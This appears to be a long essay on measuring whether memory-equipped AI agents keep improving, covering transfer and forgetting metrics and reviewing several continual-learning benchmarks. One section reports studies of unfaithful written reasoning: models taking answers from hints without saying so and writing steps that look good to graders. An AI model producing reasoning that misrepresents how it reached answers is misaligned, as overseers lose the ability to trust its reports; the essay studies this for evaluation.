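Let *A*(*s*) be the accuracy of the agent that carries the experience saved after session *s*, and *A*(0) the accuracy of the agent with nothing stored. The gain after session *s* is

*G*(*s*) = *A*(*s*) − *A*(0).

Continued improvement means that *G*(*s*) grows as *s* grows. If *G* is 4 points after session 1 and still 4 after session 100, the agent learned something useful in the first session and has added nothing since. If *G* rises to 8 by session 50 and falls to 3 by session 100, later notes have damaged earlier ones or made them harder to find. The gain at session 100 is positive in both cases, so a single comparison at that point would not distinguish them from continued improvement.

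Every saved copy is tested with the same tasks, model and grader, so none of these can explain a difference between *A*(10) and *A*(100). Computation still could, because a memory store holding a hundred sessions takes longer to search than one holding ten. The limit on tokens is therefore still necessary. The ban on writing is also essential, because if the copies could take notes during the test, the first held-out tasks would become practice for the rest.

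Several papers use versions of this design. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* saves six states, one before any learning and one after each of five opportunities to update, and tests a read-only copy of each. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, a separate program scores the solver that the agent saved after each iteration, in ten independent runs per condition. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* builds its memories from 200 household tasks and 400 shopping tasks in simulated environments, then tests them on 402 other household tasks and 4,055 other shopping tasks, during which no new memories can be written.

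All of these use environments that researchers can reset, but a working company often can't reset its own. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) points out that testing on held-out tasks is resource-intensive and often infeasible once the environment has changed. A software company can preserve a snapshot of its code and tests, but it can't restore the customers it had last spring or the outside services its product relied on then. The company also has only one history of the agent. Since the order of tasks can change which agent looks best, a rising *G*(*s*) from one history is weaker evidence than the same rise across several.

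### Transfer and forgetting

The same saved copies can show which experience helped with which tasks. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) defines measures of this for image classifiers that learn one task after another, and the formulas also apply to agents. Suppose an agent works on one kind of fault per session, for *T* sessions, and the evaluator has held-out tasks of every kind. Let *A*ⱼ(*s*) be the agent's accuracy on held-out tasks of kind *j* when it uses the experience saved after session *s*.

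Forward transfer is the effect of earlier experience on a kind of fault that the agent has not yet worked on:

FWT = 1/(*T* − 1) × Σ [*A*ⱼ(*j* − 1) − *A*ⱼ(0)], summed from *j* = 2 to *T*.

Backward transfer is the effect of later experience on kinds it has already worked on:

BWT = 1/(*T* − 1) × Σ [*A*ⱼ(*T*) − *A*ⱼ(*j*)], summed from *j* = 1 to *T* − 1.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato treat forgetting as strongly negative backward transfer. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) uses a separate measure, the best accuracy the learner ever reached on a kind after learning it, minus its final accuracy:

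FGT = 1/(*T* − 1) × Σ [max *A*ⱼ(*i*) − *A*ⱼ(*T*)], where the sum runs from *j* = 1 to *T* − 1 and the maximum from *i* = *j* to *T*.

Suppose the coding agent spends session 1 on database faults, session 2 on network faults and session 3 on timing faults, with these results on held-out tasks:

| Experience saved after | Database | Network | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stored | 50 | 40 | 30 |
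| Session 1 | 70 | 46 | 30 |
| Session 2 | 66 | 64 | 38 |
| Session 3 | 60 | 66 | 55 |

Database experience added 6 points on network faults before the agent had worked on any, and the first two sessions together added 8 on timing faults, so forward transfer averages 7. The agent lost 10 points on database faults between sessions 1 and 3 and gained 2 on network faults between sessions 2 and 3, so backward transfer averages −4. Forgetting is 5, because the gain on network faults counts as zero when averaged with the loss on database faults. Of the three measures, forward transfer is the best evidence about reasoning, because the agent has had no chance to store facts about the kind of fault being tested. The 20-point rise on database faults after a session of database work could come entirely from such facts.

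Published figures for forward transfer and forgetting are not always comparable. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), a study of robots, measures forward transfer after the robot has trained on the new task, by comparing it with a robot trained on that task alone. Yang and colleagues avoid retesting on every kind of task by inserting one recurring task that never updates the agent's memory. They measure forward transfer by comparing later scores on this task with the agent's first score, and forgetting by comparing them with its score after a short, helpful warm-up. In their coding tests, one memory system showed forward transfer of 7.0 points and forgetting of 16.2 points over the same history of mostly unhelpful tasks, so the agent still scored higher than at the start but had lost much of its gain from the warm-up.

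### A rise from 50 to 65

Suppose an agent's score rises from 50 to 65 over ten sessions. The evaluator gives the same tasks to a copy of the agent with memory turned off, and the copy's score rises from 50 to 60 because the later tasks are easier. On held-out tasks, the experience saved after session 10 raises the agent's score by 2 points.

| Comparison | Difference | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
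| Agent, session 10 minus session 1 | 65 − 50 = 15 | The agent did better on the later tasks, for unknown reasons |
| Memory-off copy, session 10 minus session 1 | 60 − 50 = 10 | The later tasks were easier |
| Agent minus memory-off copy, session 10 | 65 − 60 = 5 | Stored experience helped with that session's tasks |
| Held-out tasks, *A*(10) − *A*(0) | 2 | Stored experience may help slightly with tasks the agent has not met |

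Two thirds of the original rise had nothing to do with the agent. If both copies used similar amounts of computation, the remaining 5 points are a real benefit to the company and may justify keeping notes. But they may come entirely from remembered details about this codebase.

The benefit is smaller on the held-out tasks, which suggests that much of it depends on familiar work. Splitting the 5 points into 3 for project knowledge and 2 for general skill would be valid only if the held-out tasks were as hard as the session's tasks and offered the same opportunities to use the notes.

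The 2 points are also weak evidence on their own. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), two runs with identical starting memory on 86 held-out tasks differed by zero on average, with an uncertainty of about 7 points in each direction. Even if many repetitions confirmed the 2 points, they would show a difference at only one point in time. If the experience saved after session 3 also added 2 points, the agent stopped improving in its first week or so. All four differences compare numbers of completed tasks, so none of them measures reasoning directly.

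### Stored knowledge on unfamiliar tasks

A large gain on tasks the agent has never seen can come from stored knowledge rather than better reasoning. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out multi-step jobs in simulated apps. An agent collected guidelines from one group of tasks and used them on another, with the same model and control loop throughout. On the hardest tier, the share of scenarios it completed rose from 19.1% to 47.6%. This is strong evidence that the guidelines were useful beyond the tasks that produced them. But the apps recur across tasks, so a guideline about how one app's interface behaves could help with a new job in that app even if the agent reasoned no better than before.

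*Experience Rot* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the final tasks depend on information from an earlier task. Agents succeeded 3–10% of the time without that task and 97–100% of the time with valid earlier tasks in the conversation. To gain these roughly 90 points, the agents needed only the right information. When the only earlier task in the conversation was out of date, success fell to 46%. Making stored facts false in this way is a useful test because it shows how much of a gain depended on them.

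Knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate, because an agent with frozen weights can reason better in practice by using what it has stored. A doctor who has learned a procedure for narrowing down a diagnosis reasons better than one who has not, even though she is remembering the procedure. The same should apply to an agent whose notes include an instruction to list several causes of a fault and run the test that distinguishes between them. It matters how widely the notes apply. A note that the billing tests need a database helps with one project, but a good method of diagnosis should help even with faults that resemble nothing in the notes. Evaluators can measure this difference by varying the tasks and the notes.

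One variation is to give the agent a task that looks different but has the same structure. If the agent has learned about tests that fail because a database is off, the new task might involve a test in another programming language that fails because a message queue is off. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, test each new lesson on such cases. They also use boundary cases, which look like the original but call for a different response. For example, a test might fail with the same error message when the database is running but a password has expired. Many lessons, especially broad and vague ones, improved performance on the first kind of case and worsened it on the second. An agent that reasons well about a rule should do well on both, because reasoning well includes recognising when the rule does not apply.

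A harder variation requires a new combination of methods. Suppose the agent's notes describe how to search a program's history for the change that introduced a fault, and how to replace the system clock with a fake one. A held-out fault might require running old versions of the program with the fake clock, a combination the notes don't include. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) applies this idea to systems that learn to predict their environment. Its final task combines parts of earlier ones, and it measures transfer by how much faster the system learns that task than it would from scratch. With a language agent, the evaluator could add a third copy whose notes contain the two methods written out by a person. If the experienced agent did no better than this copy, its advantage would come from having the methods available.

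The evaluator can also edit the notes to keep the methods but remove most of the facts. *Memory as Belief* (2026) prompts its agent to write memories that replace one-off names and numbers with general terms, leave out exact answers, and keep procedures, checks and reusable formulas. Similar instructions would work for editing an existing memory store. If the full notes add 8 points on held-out tasks and the stripped notes add 3, the methods are useful without the facts, but most of the gain depended on the facts. This split is approximate, because a method may be of little use without a fact it relies on, and the editing may have accidentally removed useful detail.

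A simpler check is to compare how well the agent performs with its distilled lessons and with raw transcripts of similar past tasks. *Memory Tax* (2026) includes this comparison. In web tasks, the distilled versions could do better than retrieved transcripts, but in tool-use tasks several of them did worse. If raw transcripts work just as well, extracting general lessons has added no measurable benefit, although the model may still draw its own lessons from the transcripts as it reads them.

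### Grading the steps

All of these tests still count completed tasks. Such outcome measures are hard to dispute, but they give little information about how the agent succeeded. A grader could use process measures to assess the work itself. For a coding agent, the grader could record whether the true cause was among the agent's first hypotheses, whether its next test could distinguish between them, and whether it dropped a hypothesis when the evidence went against it. If the agent improved on these measures with unfamiliar faults, that would be much stronger evidence of better reasoning than an increase in completed tasks alone.

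*BenchTrace* (2026) measures the task score, whether an agent's reflections on its failures are correct, and whether it avoids repeating earlier failures. On five of its six tasks, methods that learned from experience generally improved both the score and the avoidance of old failures. On the sixth, group travel planning, the agents' reflections were correct least often, and the agent that did not learn from experience scored highest. *BenchTrace* treats avoiding old failures as meaningful progress even when the score stays flat, which is reasonable when success requires a long chain of correct steps. But an agent can avoid a recorded mistake just by remembering it, so the correctness of its reflections on new failures is better evidence about its reasoning.

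Other process measures track how an agent stores and uses its experience. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four conditions: the agent has kept a record, retrieved it, used it in a decision, and done better as a result. A record in the context window satisfies only the first two. Xue and colleagues score the evidence that an agent saved, retrieved and updated what it was supposed to. Two agent frameworks with the same gain, 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, scored 0.64 and 0.57 on this measure. Such measures help show whether memory produced a gain, but an agent can retrieve the right note and still draw a poor conclusion from it.

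Calibration, the match between an agent's confidence and its success, can also be measured without reading the agent's reasoning. Before submitting each fix, the agent states the probability *p* that it will work. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the fix works and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time and always answers 60% scores 0.24. If it instead answers 90% for the fixes that work and 20% for those that fail, it scores 0.022. The agent could get the first score by using a note of its past success rate, but to get the second it has to tell good fixes from bad ones. If it can do this on unfamiliar faults after many sessions but couldn't at the start, its judgement has probably improved.

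### The limits of written reasoning

Grading an agent's hypotheses and steps usually means grading what it writes, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" when it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models took an answer from a hint in the prompt but did not mention the hint in their reasoning. It also cites evidence of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing steps long after it has settled on an answer.

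Agents with stored experience are especially likely to earn higher grades without reasoning better, because their notes can change what they write in their transcripts. Suppose an agent's notes say that good engineers list three possible causes before changing any code. Its transcripts will then list three causes, and a grader will probably give them higher marks, even if the agent chose its fix from the first line of the error message.

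*Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that other studies found written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. Graders should therefore use problems that the model cannot solve without working through them in writing. They can also test a stated reason directly. *Position* (2026) describes changing a factor that the model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. For example, if an agent writes that it restarted the message queue because of a timeout in the log, graders can remove the timeout and run the task again. If the agent still restarts the queue, it was probably not acting on the reason it gave.

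An agent that runs the relevant test and changes its plan in response to the result gives stronger evidence of reasoning than one that only writes that it has ruled out a cause. But a stored routine could produce the same sequence of commands without any inference. Higher process grades therefore support a claim of better reasoning only when the agent also solves more problems that its notes do not cover and adapts its choices as the evidence changes.

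## Experiments that switch stored experience on and off

Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 compare agents' scores on the same tasks with and without stored experience. Agents usually scored higher with it, sometimes by a wide margin, but some scored lower. All four benchmarks measure task success and none grades reasoning, although two include exam questions that are hard to answer without reasoning.

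Asawa and colleagues built Continual Learning Bench from 301 problems in six domains: repairing software, querying a database, monitoring radio signals, estimating survival from a disease, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker. The problems in each domain share a hidden structure that an agent can discover as it works, such as the layout of the code or the habits of an opponent. PAST-Bench, by Xue and colleagues, has 204 episodes of invented office work in 26 scenarios. An early episode typically gives a personal assistant a preference, a procedure or a correction that it needs in later episodes, each of which runs in a fresh session.

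The other two benchmarks reuse existing tests. Yan and colleagues built AgentStream from 50 tasks in each of six benchmarks, which cover simulated apps, function calls, web research, academic questions, software faults and telephone support. Wei and colleagues built Evo-Memory by turning sets of exam questions and several simulated environments into task streams.

| Benchmark | Models | What the agents stored | Feedback | What counted |
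|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual Learning Bench | GPT-5.4, two Claude models, two Gemini models | Full history, notes, extracted facts or a playbook | Depends on the domain: query results, failed tests, hand outcomes or a score | Accuracy, profit or number of steps |
| PAST-Bench | Seven models in one harness, and one model in several | Memories, skills, user profiles, past sessions | Rules and corrections in earlier episodes | Completion of the task and recovery from tool errors |
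| AgentStream | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 | Prompt text, memories, strategies, skills | The agent's own assessment and visible results of its actions | Task success |
| Evo-Memory | Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 models | Past tasks with their solutions, workflows, cheat sheets | Whether each attempt was correct | Correct answers, goals reached, number of steps |

### A database with obscure column names

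For example, in the database domain of Continual Learning Bench, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews in three departments. Asawa and colleagues abbreviated the column names and deliberately added irregularities, such as listing Electronics prices in whole cents while the other two departments use dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the query budget used, and a wrong or late answer scores 0.

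To answer question 8, an agent must count the verified purchases in electronics. An agent that has learned which table holds the electronics reviews, and that the "vrf" column marks verified purchases, needs one query and scores 0.93. A copy with its memory switched off has to find both facts again, which takes two or three queries and gives a score of 0.87 or 0.80.

After question 20, the database gains a new column with updated electronics prices, but the old column stays. A query based on the agent's earlier knowledge will therefore run normally and return an outdated price. The agent has to notice the new column and stop relying on what it learned before.

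Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did best in this domain, scoring 22.1 out of 40 with memory and 8.2 without it. Shorter searches probably account for less than half of that difference, because saving two queries on every question would add only 5.3 points. The rest probably came from questions on which the agent scored zero without memory. Asawa and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. The memory-off score often fell to zero, while the score with memory stayed above a minimum level.

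This gain is large and useful, but much of it came from knowledge of one database. The benchmark's design encourages this kind of gain, because Asawa and colleagues chose structures that a model could not know from its training, so that even a strong model would have to learn something to score well. The gain is therefore good evidence that the agent learned from experience, but weak evidence that its general reasoning improved.

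### Full histories and distilled notes

Continual Learning Bench found that keeping everything in context beat systems designed to manage memory. Asawa and colleagues compared a full history with a notepad that the model edits, with Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, and with ACE, which keeps a playbook and updates it after each problem. They report each gain as a percentage of the points still available above the memory-off copy's score. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest gain, 25.4%, compared with 18.2% with a notepad. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history and 8.6% with ACE. Each run cost $18.40 with the full history and $62.80 with ACE.

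The finding holds better for final scores than for gains. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 scored lower than the full history but had almost the same gain, 20.2%. On the public leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain, Mem0 has the larger gain, 22.4% compared with 18.9%. The leaderboard lists only the twelve combinations of model and memory in the paper, but some of its totals differ. For example, the gain for GPT-5.4 with a notepad is 7.8% in the paper and 15.6% on the leaderboard. Gaps of a few points between systems are therefore not a firm basis for choosing one.

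The best kind of memory also depended on the domain. In the radio domain, an agent reports every transmitter that uses a band of frequencies, including those currently silent. Asawa and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gained 26.4 points out of 90 there with its full history, 14.0 with Mem0 and almost nothing with ACE. In the database domain, where a few facts answer many questions, Mem0 added 12.9 points and the full history 8.3. For sales forecasts, Sonnet 4.6 gained more from a notepad than from its full history.

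The baseline also has a weakness, because Asawa and colleagues ran most agents with memory five times but each memory-off copy only once. Subtracting the gains from the scores gives memory-off results for GPT-5.4 of 8.1 to 10.0 on the 19 software faults, depending on the harness. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between harnesses. But only one of GPT-5.4's five gains on these faults was larger than the spread, so chance variation in the single baseline runs could have hidden or created most of them.

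The full history also benefits from the small number of problems in each domain. There are between 12 and 120, so a large context window can hold most or all of the record. The full history would lose this advantage over a year of work.

Evo-Memory provides independent evidence that distilling experience can lose something valuable. One of its simplest methods, ExpRAG, retrieves the four most similar past tasks with their solutions and puts them in the prompt. Wei and colleagues found that this raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average on the exam and tool-use questions from 0.54 to 0.59. Four systems that condense past work into memories, cheat sheets or workflows scored between 0.48 and 0.52, below the model with no memory, and all four also scored below the no-memory baseline with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A more elaborate method, ReMem, beat ExpRAG with Gemini. It lets the model discard unhelpful past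 tasks before acting, without rewriting the rest.

### Facts, procedures and inferences

PAST-Bench separates four abilities, and the gains were much larger for some than for others. Xue and colleagues scored each on a scale from 0 to 1 and tested seven models in the open-source Hermes harness:

| Ability | Example | Gain across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Leave an outside observer off the list when sharing a meeting note | 0.23 to 0.37 |
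| Update | Use the corrected date of a software freeze | 0.12 to 0.36 |
| Reuse of procedures | Sort incident tickets by a method learned earlier | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| Information gathering | Look up a past decision before acting on a queue | 0.05 to 0.11 |

The memory and update gains are close to what a recall test would show, because the later prompt leaves out the decisive fact. In one episode, an assistant had learned from the user that outside observers may appear in summaries but must not receive the source note. A copy without that rule has no reason to treat the observer differently from anyone else at the meeting. Applying the rule at the right moment does take some judgement, and Hermes with the MiniMax-M2.7 model failed to apply it even with memory switched on.

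Gains were smaller for procedures, which are closer to a way of working. Based on the transcripts, many agents seem to have failed when saving them. Xue and colleagues found successful procedures that stayed in the old transcript or ended up scattered across near-duplicate notes. In one later episode, the assistant was prompted to open its saved procedure for sorting tickets, but it had never saved one and produced no answer. The small gain for information gathering means something different. The researchers placed the relevant records in memory before the first episode, so that test measures whether an agent thinks to look something up, which it could do equally well in its first episode.

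Continual Learning Bench shows a similar division. Some of the clearest gains came where memory preserved data that the memory-off copy no longer had. In the sales domain, the agent has to forecast demand at three stores over five years, but it sees only one store's figures for the past year at a time and then loses access to them. With memory, it can combine data from several years and stores. A memory-off copy must estimate growth from a single year at a single store, so its forecasts will be worse even if its statistical reasoning is just as good.

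Gains from memory were smaller and less reliable when the agent had to infer something that no single observation showed. In poker, Asawa and colleagues used opponents with fixed weaknesses, such as one who calls every bet and never bluffs. An expert who knew these strategies would win about 1,140 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over 120 hands. The largest gain from memory was 59 big blinds, and Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 202 fewer than the same model with memory off. In the disease domain, the agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients from a series of studies that used different names and recorded different variables. No system worked out the common pattern behind the studies.

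Two transcripts show how agents went wrong. In the first, from the sales domain, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and submitted a nearly flat five-year forecast of 227 to 230 a year. When its overall score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth from 321 to 580. Asawa and colleagues describe this as letting the latest observation outweigh a longer record, which here was several years of evidence about New York.

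The second transcript, from the disease domain, shows the opposite fault. The agent had relevant evidence in its record but didn't recognise that the evidence applied. At the fifteenth study, the data lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 groups. The agent had seen variables of that kind in earlier studies, but it concluded that the 28 groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same three survival estimates.

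Asawa and colleagues also measured when each agent's gains occurred. Every domain has stages with different conditions, such as a new opponent or a changed database. The first problem of a stage shows what an agent can carry over from earlier stages, because it has not yet received feedback on the new conditions. GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing on these first problems, either with its full history or with ACE. Its gains came mostly from adapting within each stage, so its experience would be less useful when the work changes.

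### When a larger gain means a worse agent

The gain is the agent's score minus the score of its memory-off copy, so it can be large because the copy did badly. In the disease domain, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of any system but also the lowest score. Asawa and colleagues set zero at the accuracy of a forecaster who gives every group the study's overall survival rate. The agent scored below zero with its notepad, and its memory-off copy scored even lower.

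Xue and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to improve Hermes. One change forced the agent to check its memory before any action that depended on the past. With MiniMax-M2.7, this raised the average gain from 0.13 to 0.17, the largest gain of any single change they tried. But the score with memory switched on fell from 0.66 to 0.55, so a company that selected a harness by its gain would have chosen the version that completed less of the work.

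The full redesign, Hermes+, combined five changes. Its score with memory was still 0.66, and its gain of 0.15 was not reliably different from the original 0.13. Its gain on replacing outdated facts rose from 0.12 to 0.24, but it used about two and a half times as many tokens per episode. Its gain on procedures was slightly negative.

### Where experience did harm

The agents in AgentStream never saw the correct answers. After each task, an agent reviewed its attempt and any visible results, such as error messages, and updated its memory. Yan and colleagues arranged the 300 tasks in three ways. In the first, the agent started each benchmark with an empty memory. In the second, it worked through the six benchmarks in order and kept its memory throughout. In the third, it received tasks from all six in random order. They tested five methods of storing experience with each model and averaged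 the results over three shuffles of the tasks.

| Model | Memory-off score | Gain, separate memories | Gain, one benchmark after another | Gain, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.8 | −0.35 | −0.78 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6 | +2.71 | +1.98 | +2.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9 | +1.75 | +1.05 | +0.90 |

One percentage point is three tasks out of 300, so all of these effects are small. Scores also varied widely around the averages. A-Mem, which links related memories, raised GPT-5.4's score on mixed tasks from 45.8 to 50.4. Almost all of the increase came from the telephone-support tasks, where scores varied greatly from one shuffle to another. When A-Mem ran on those tasks alone, its standard deviation was 36 points. Yan and colleagues don't report the spread of the memory-off scores, which makes it harder to tell which small gains and losses are real.

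Memory hurt performance most consistently on AppWorld, where agents carry out jobs in simulated apps. GPT-5.4 scored 44.6% without memory and between 32.9% and 42.9% with it, doing worse in all fifteen combinations of method and stream. Claude Opus 4.7 used the same methods on the same tasks and improved in fourteen of the fifteen.

Yan and colleagues suggest that a model has to solve enough tasks on its own before it can learn from its experience, because otherwise it mostly stores failures. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall score, which fits this explanation. But on AppWorld, GPT-5.4 had the highest memory-off score of the three models. It had at least as many successes to learn from as Claude and still got worse. Perhaps the problem was instead that it judged its attempts less accurately or wrote less useful lessons.

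The risk of harm also depended on how lessons were stored. ACE puts its lessons directly into the prompt, so when tasks are mixed, an agent fixing software also has to read lessons about telephone support. Averaged over the three models, ACE gained 2.3 points when each benchmark had its own memory and lost 1.3 when the tasks were mixed. Methods that retrieve only the entries relevant to the current task did better with mixed tasks than with separate memories. A company that uses one agent for several unrelated jobs therefore has reason to prefer retrieval or to keep a separate memory for each job.

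In PAST-Bench, memory caused broad harm in one case. With MiniMax-M2.7, the Agent-Zero harness, which delegates work among several agents, scored 0.27 lower on the memory scenarios with its memory on than with it off. Xue and colleagues gave the other three harnesses the same model and tasks, and all three scored higher on these scenarios with memory on. The harm therefore came from how Agent-Zero handled its memory or from its interaction with the model.

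### Exam questions as a test of reasoning

Most of these tasks reward knowledge of a particular user, database or set of apps. Gains on exam questions are less likely to come from such knowledge, because the answer to one question seldom contains the answer to another. Evo-Memory includes two well-known sets of exam questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer with a web search. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, of which Wei and colleagues used economics, engineering and philosophy. The agent answered the questions in sequence and was told after each one whether it had been right.

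| Questions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no memory | Claude with ExpRAG | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no memory | Gemini with ExpRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 55% | 70% | 48% | 42% |
| MMLU-Pro economics | 84% | 85% | 83% | 83% |
| MMLU-Pro engineering | 63% | 67% | 46% | 43% |
| MMLU-Pro philosophy | 78% | 80% | 75% | 78% |

Claude's rise on GPQA is the most interesting result for reasoning. Claude answered about 30 more questions correctly, too many to attribute comfortably to chance. Gemini answered about 12 fewer correctly, which could be noise, but it certainly showed no comparable rise. On MMLU-Pro, which has several hundred questions in each subject, the effects were small and did not all go in the same direction.

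Even Claude's 15-point gain has several possible explanations. ExpRAG adds four earlier questions and their answers to the prompt, and language models often do better when a prompt contains solved examples. Claude may have learned a method for solving such problems from the examples, which would count as better reasoning in practice. Or the examples may have helped it recall relevant physics or chemistry. Or they may have led it to set out its answer more carefully, which solved questions from a textbook could have done as well. Only this last explanation makes the agent's own experience unnecessary. An evaluator could test it by replacing the retrieved examples with solved questions from another source.

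The result also doesn't show continued improvement, because it gives one accuracy for the entire stream. Wei and colleagues plot accuracy as the questions accumulate and report that ReMem pulls ahead of their baseline on GPQA after a slow start. We would expect a slow start from any method that has nothing to retrieve at first. Distinguishing this from continued learning would require testing saved copies on held-out questions.

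AgentStream is a second test of this kind, without correct answers as feedback. Its academic questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers dozens of disciplines at expert level. Yan and colleagues found that stored experience lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score in twelve of fifteen combinations, from 38% to as little as 27.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro started at 52% and stayed within about three points of that. If reviewing its own work had made either model a better reasoner in general, its score on these questions should have risen noticeably.

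GPT-5.4 improved in all fifteen combinations, to between 4.7% and 14.7%, but its starting score of 2%, or one correct answer out of 50, was strangely low compared with those of the other two models. Something in the set-up may have prevented GPT-5.4 from giving usable answers, and its memory may have helped it work around the problem. If so, it would have become more successful at the task, but its scientific reasoning would hardly have improved.

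### How far feedback explains the differences

The benchmarks' results differ most for GPT-5.4. In PAST-Bench, Xue and colleagues found that it gained more from stored experience than any other model, with an average gain of 0.24. In AgentStream, at the same "medium" reasoning setting, stored experience made it slightly worse in every kind of stream. The model can evidently use a memory, so the difference must come from what the memory contained or how the tasks related to one another.

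Feedback probably explains part of the difference. An assistant in PAST-Bench often receives the right rule or the corrected fact from the user and only has to store and apply it, whereas an agent in AgentStream has to decide for itself whether it succeeded. If it wrongly concludes that a method worked, it may save the method and repeat the mistake on later tasks.

Wei and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the quality of stored experience matters. In their main experiments, agents kept a record of their successes. When the researchers added failed attempts to the memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash with ExpRAG fell from 59% to 25% on simulated household tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet held steady on those tasks but fell from 46% to 27% on simulated science experiments. ReMem, which can remove unhelpful entries, lost at most nine points on either set of tasks. Each entry showed whether the attempt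 had succeeded. An agent that mistakes its failures for successes might do even worse.

An agent does not always need to be told whether its answers were right to benefit from stored experience, however. In the radio domain of Continual Learning Bench, the scans themselves contain the useful information, so an agent can benefit from remembering a transmitter it saw earlier. In AgentStream, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 improved while relying on their own assessments, but GPT-5.4 got worse under the same condition. The lack of feedback may therefore explain why the gains in AgentStream were small, but not why two models improved and one got worse.

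### How far related tasks explain them

The other likely factor is how much the tasks have in common. Later episodes in PAST-Bench depend on earlier ones by design, and so do many problems in Continual Learning Bench. Two software faults from different projects, or two exam questions from different disciplines, may share almost nothing. Wei and colleagues found that ReMem's improvement was larger on Evo-Memory datasets with more similar tasks, with correlations of 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ReMem helped most with household chores and symbolic planning. But those tasks also have many steps, and remembering a successful sequence of actions can save much trial and error, so the correlation may not be due to similarity alone.

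The measured gain on household tasks also depends heavily on the baseline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 18% of these tasks in the plainest set-up, 51% with ReAct, and 92% with ReMem. ReAct writes out its thoughts between actions but stores no experience. ReMem also writes out its thoughts, so ReAct is the fairer baseline, and the gain over it is 41 points rather than 74. Neither baseline is quite a memory-off copy, which would be ReMem with an empty memory.

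In AgentStream, Yan and colleagues changed the mixture of tasks but kept the feedback method the same, which shows the effect of mixing tasks more clearly. Moving from separate memories to mixed tasks reduced the average gain only from 1.4 points to 0.9, although it hurt ACE badly. Even the agents that stayed within one benchmark gained far less than those in PAST-Bench or Evo-Memory, so interference between different kinds of work cannot explain most of the gap between AgentStream and those two studies.

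The order of related tasks can also matter. Wei and colleagues sorted the household and science tasks by difficulty and ran them in both directions. ExpRAG's average success rate was 57% when the easy tasks came first and 69% when the hard ones did. For ReMem, the rates were 77% and 81%. Solutions to hard tasks may be more useful later, perhaps because a hard task can include the steps of several easy ones. The 12-point difference for ExpRAG is several times larger than the average gains in AgentStream.

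Feedback and relatedness account for the broad pattern. Gains were large when later tasks needed information from earlier ones and the agent had good reason to trust that information. They were small or negative when the agent had to extract its own lessons from loosely related work. But feedback and relatedness usually changed together between benchmarks, as did the models, harnesses and scoring. Rerunning AgentStream with the true result supplied after every task would separate the effects of feedback and relatedness. If GPT-5.4 then improved on AppWorld, its earlier losses came from misjudging its own work, but if it still got worse, the problem would be how it writes or uses its lessons.

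## Experiments in repeated practice at one task

Most of these benchmarks give an agent a different task each time, so its score depends partly on how much the tasks have in common. Repeating a single task removes this dependence. The agent attempts the task many times and may take notes, and the evaluator plots its score against the attempt number. If the model and harness stay the same, the early attempts are a rough baseline for the later ones.

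A line that keeps rising shows that experience with the task helped, but not what the agent learned from it. An agent that memorised the location of a treasure could produce the same line as one that learned to plan its route. A flat line can also have several causes. The agent may have learned nothing, or it may have started too close to the maximum score to improve. It may also have been trying risky strategies, which lowers its scores during practice even if it is learning a lot. Evaluators can allow for this experimentation by telling the agent in advance which attempts will count.

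It also matters whether the evaluator plots the score of each attempt or the best score so far. The best score can never fall and tends to rise through luck alone. An agent with no memory and a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

### An obscure card game

The clearest use of this design is the benchmark EBR-bench. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, introduced it in July 2026 in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*. Agents repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a game in which a player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and pursues objectives. Epoch AI wanted a game that models were unlikely to know from training, so that they would start out weak with room to improve. The game is almost entirely card-based, so poor vision is unlikely to explain a low score. It requires long-term strategy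 as well as turn-by-turn tactics, and people may need dozens of playthroughs to master it.

Each playthrough covers the first five days of the game's campaign and has 21 objectives. A person takes two to four hours to play these five days. The agent receives the rulebook, a card database and a map. In the original set-up, it played either 10 or 30 times and was told that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count, which left 8 or 24 for practice.

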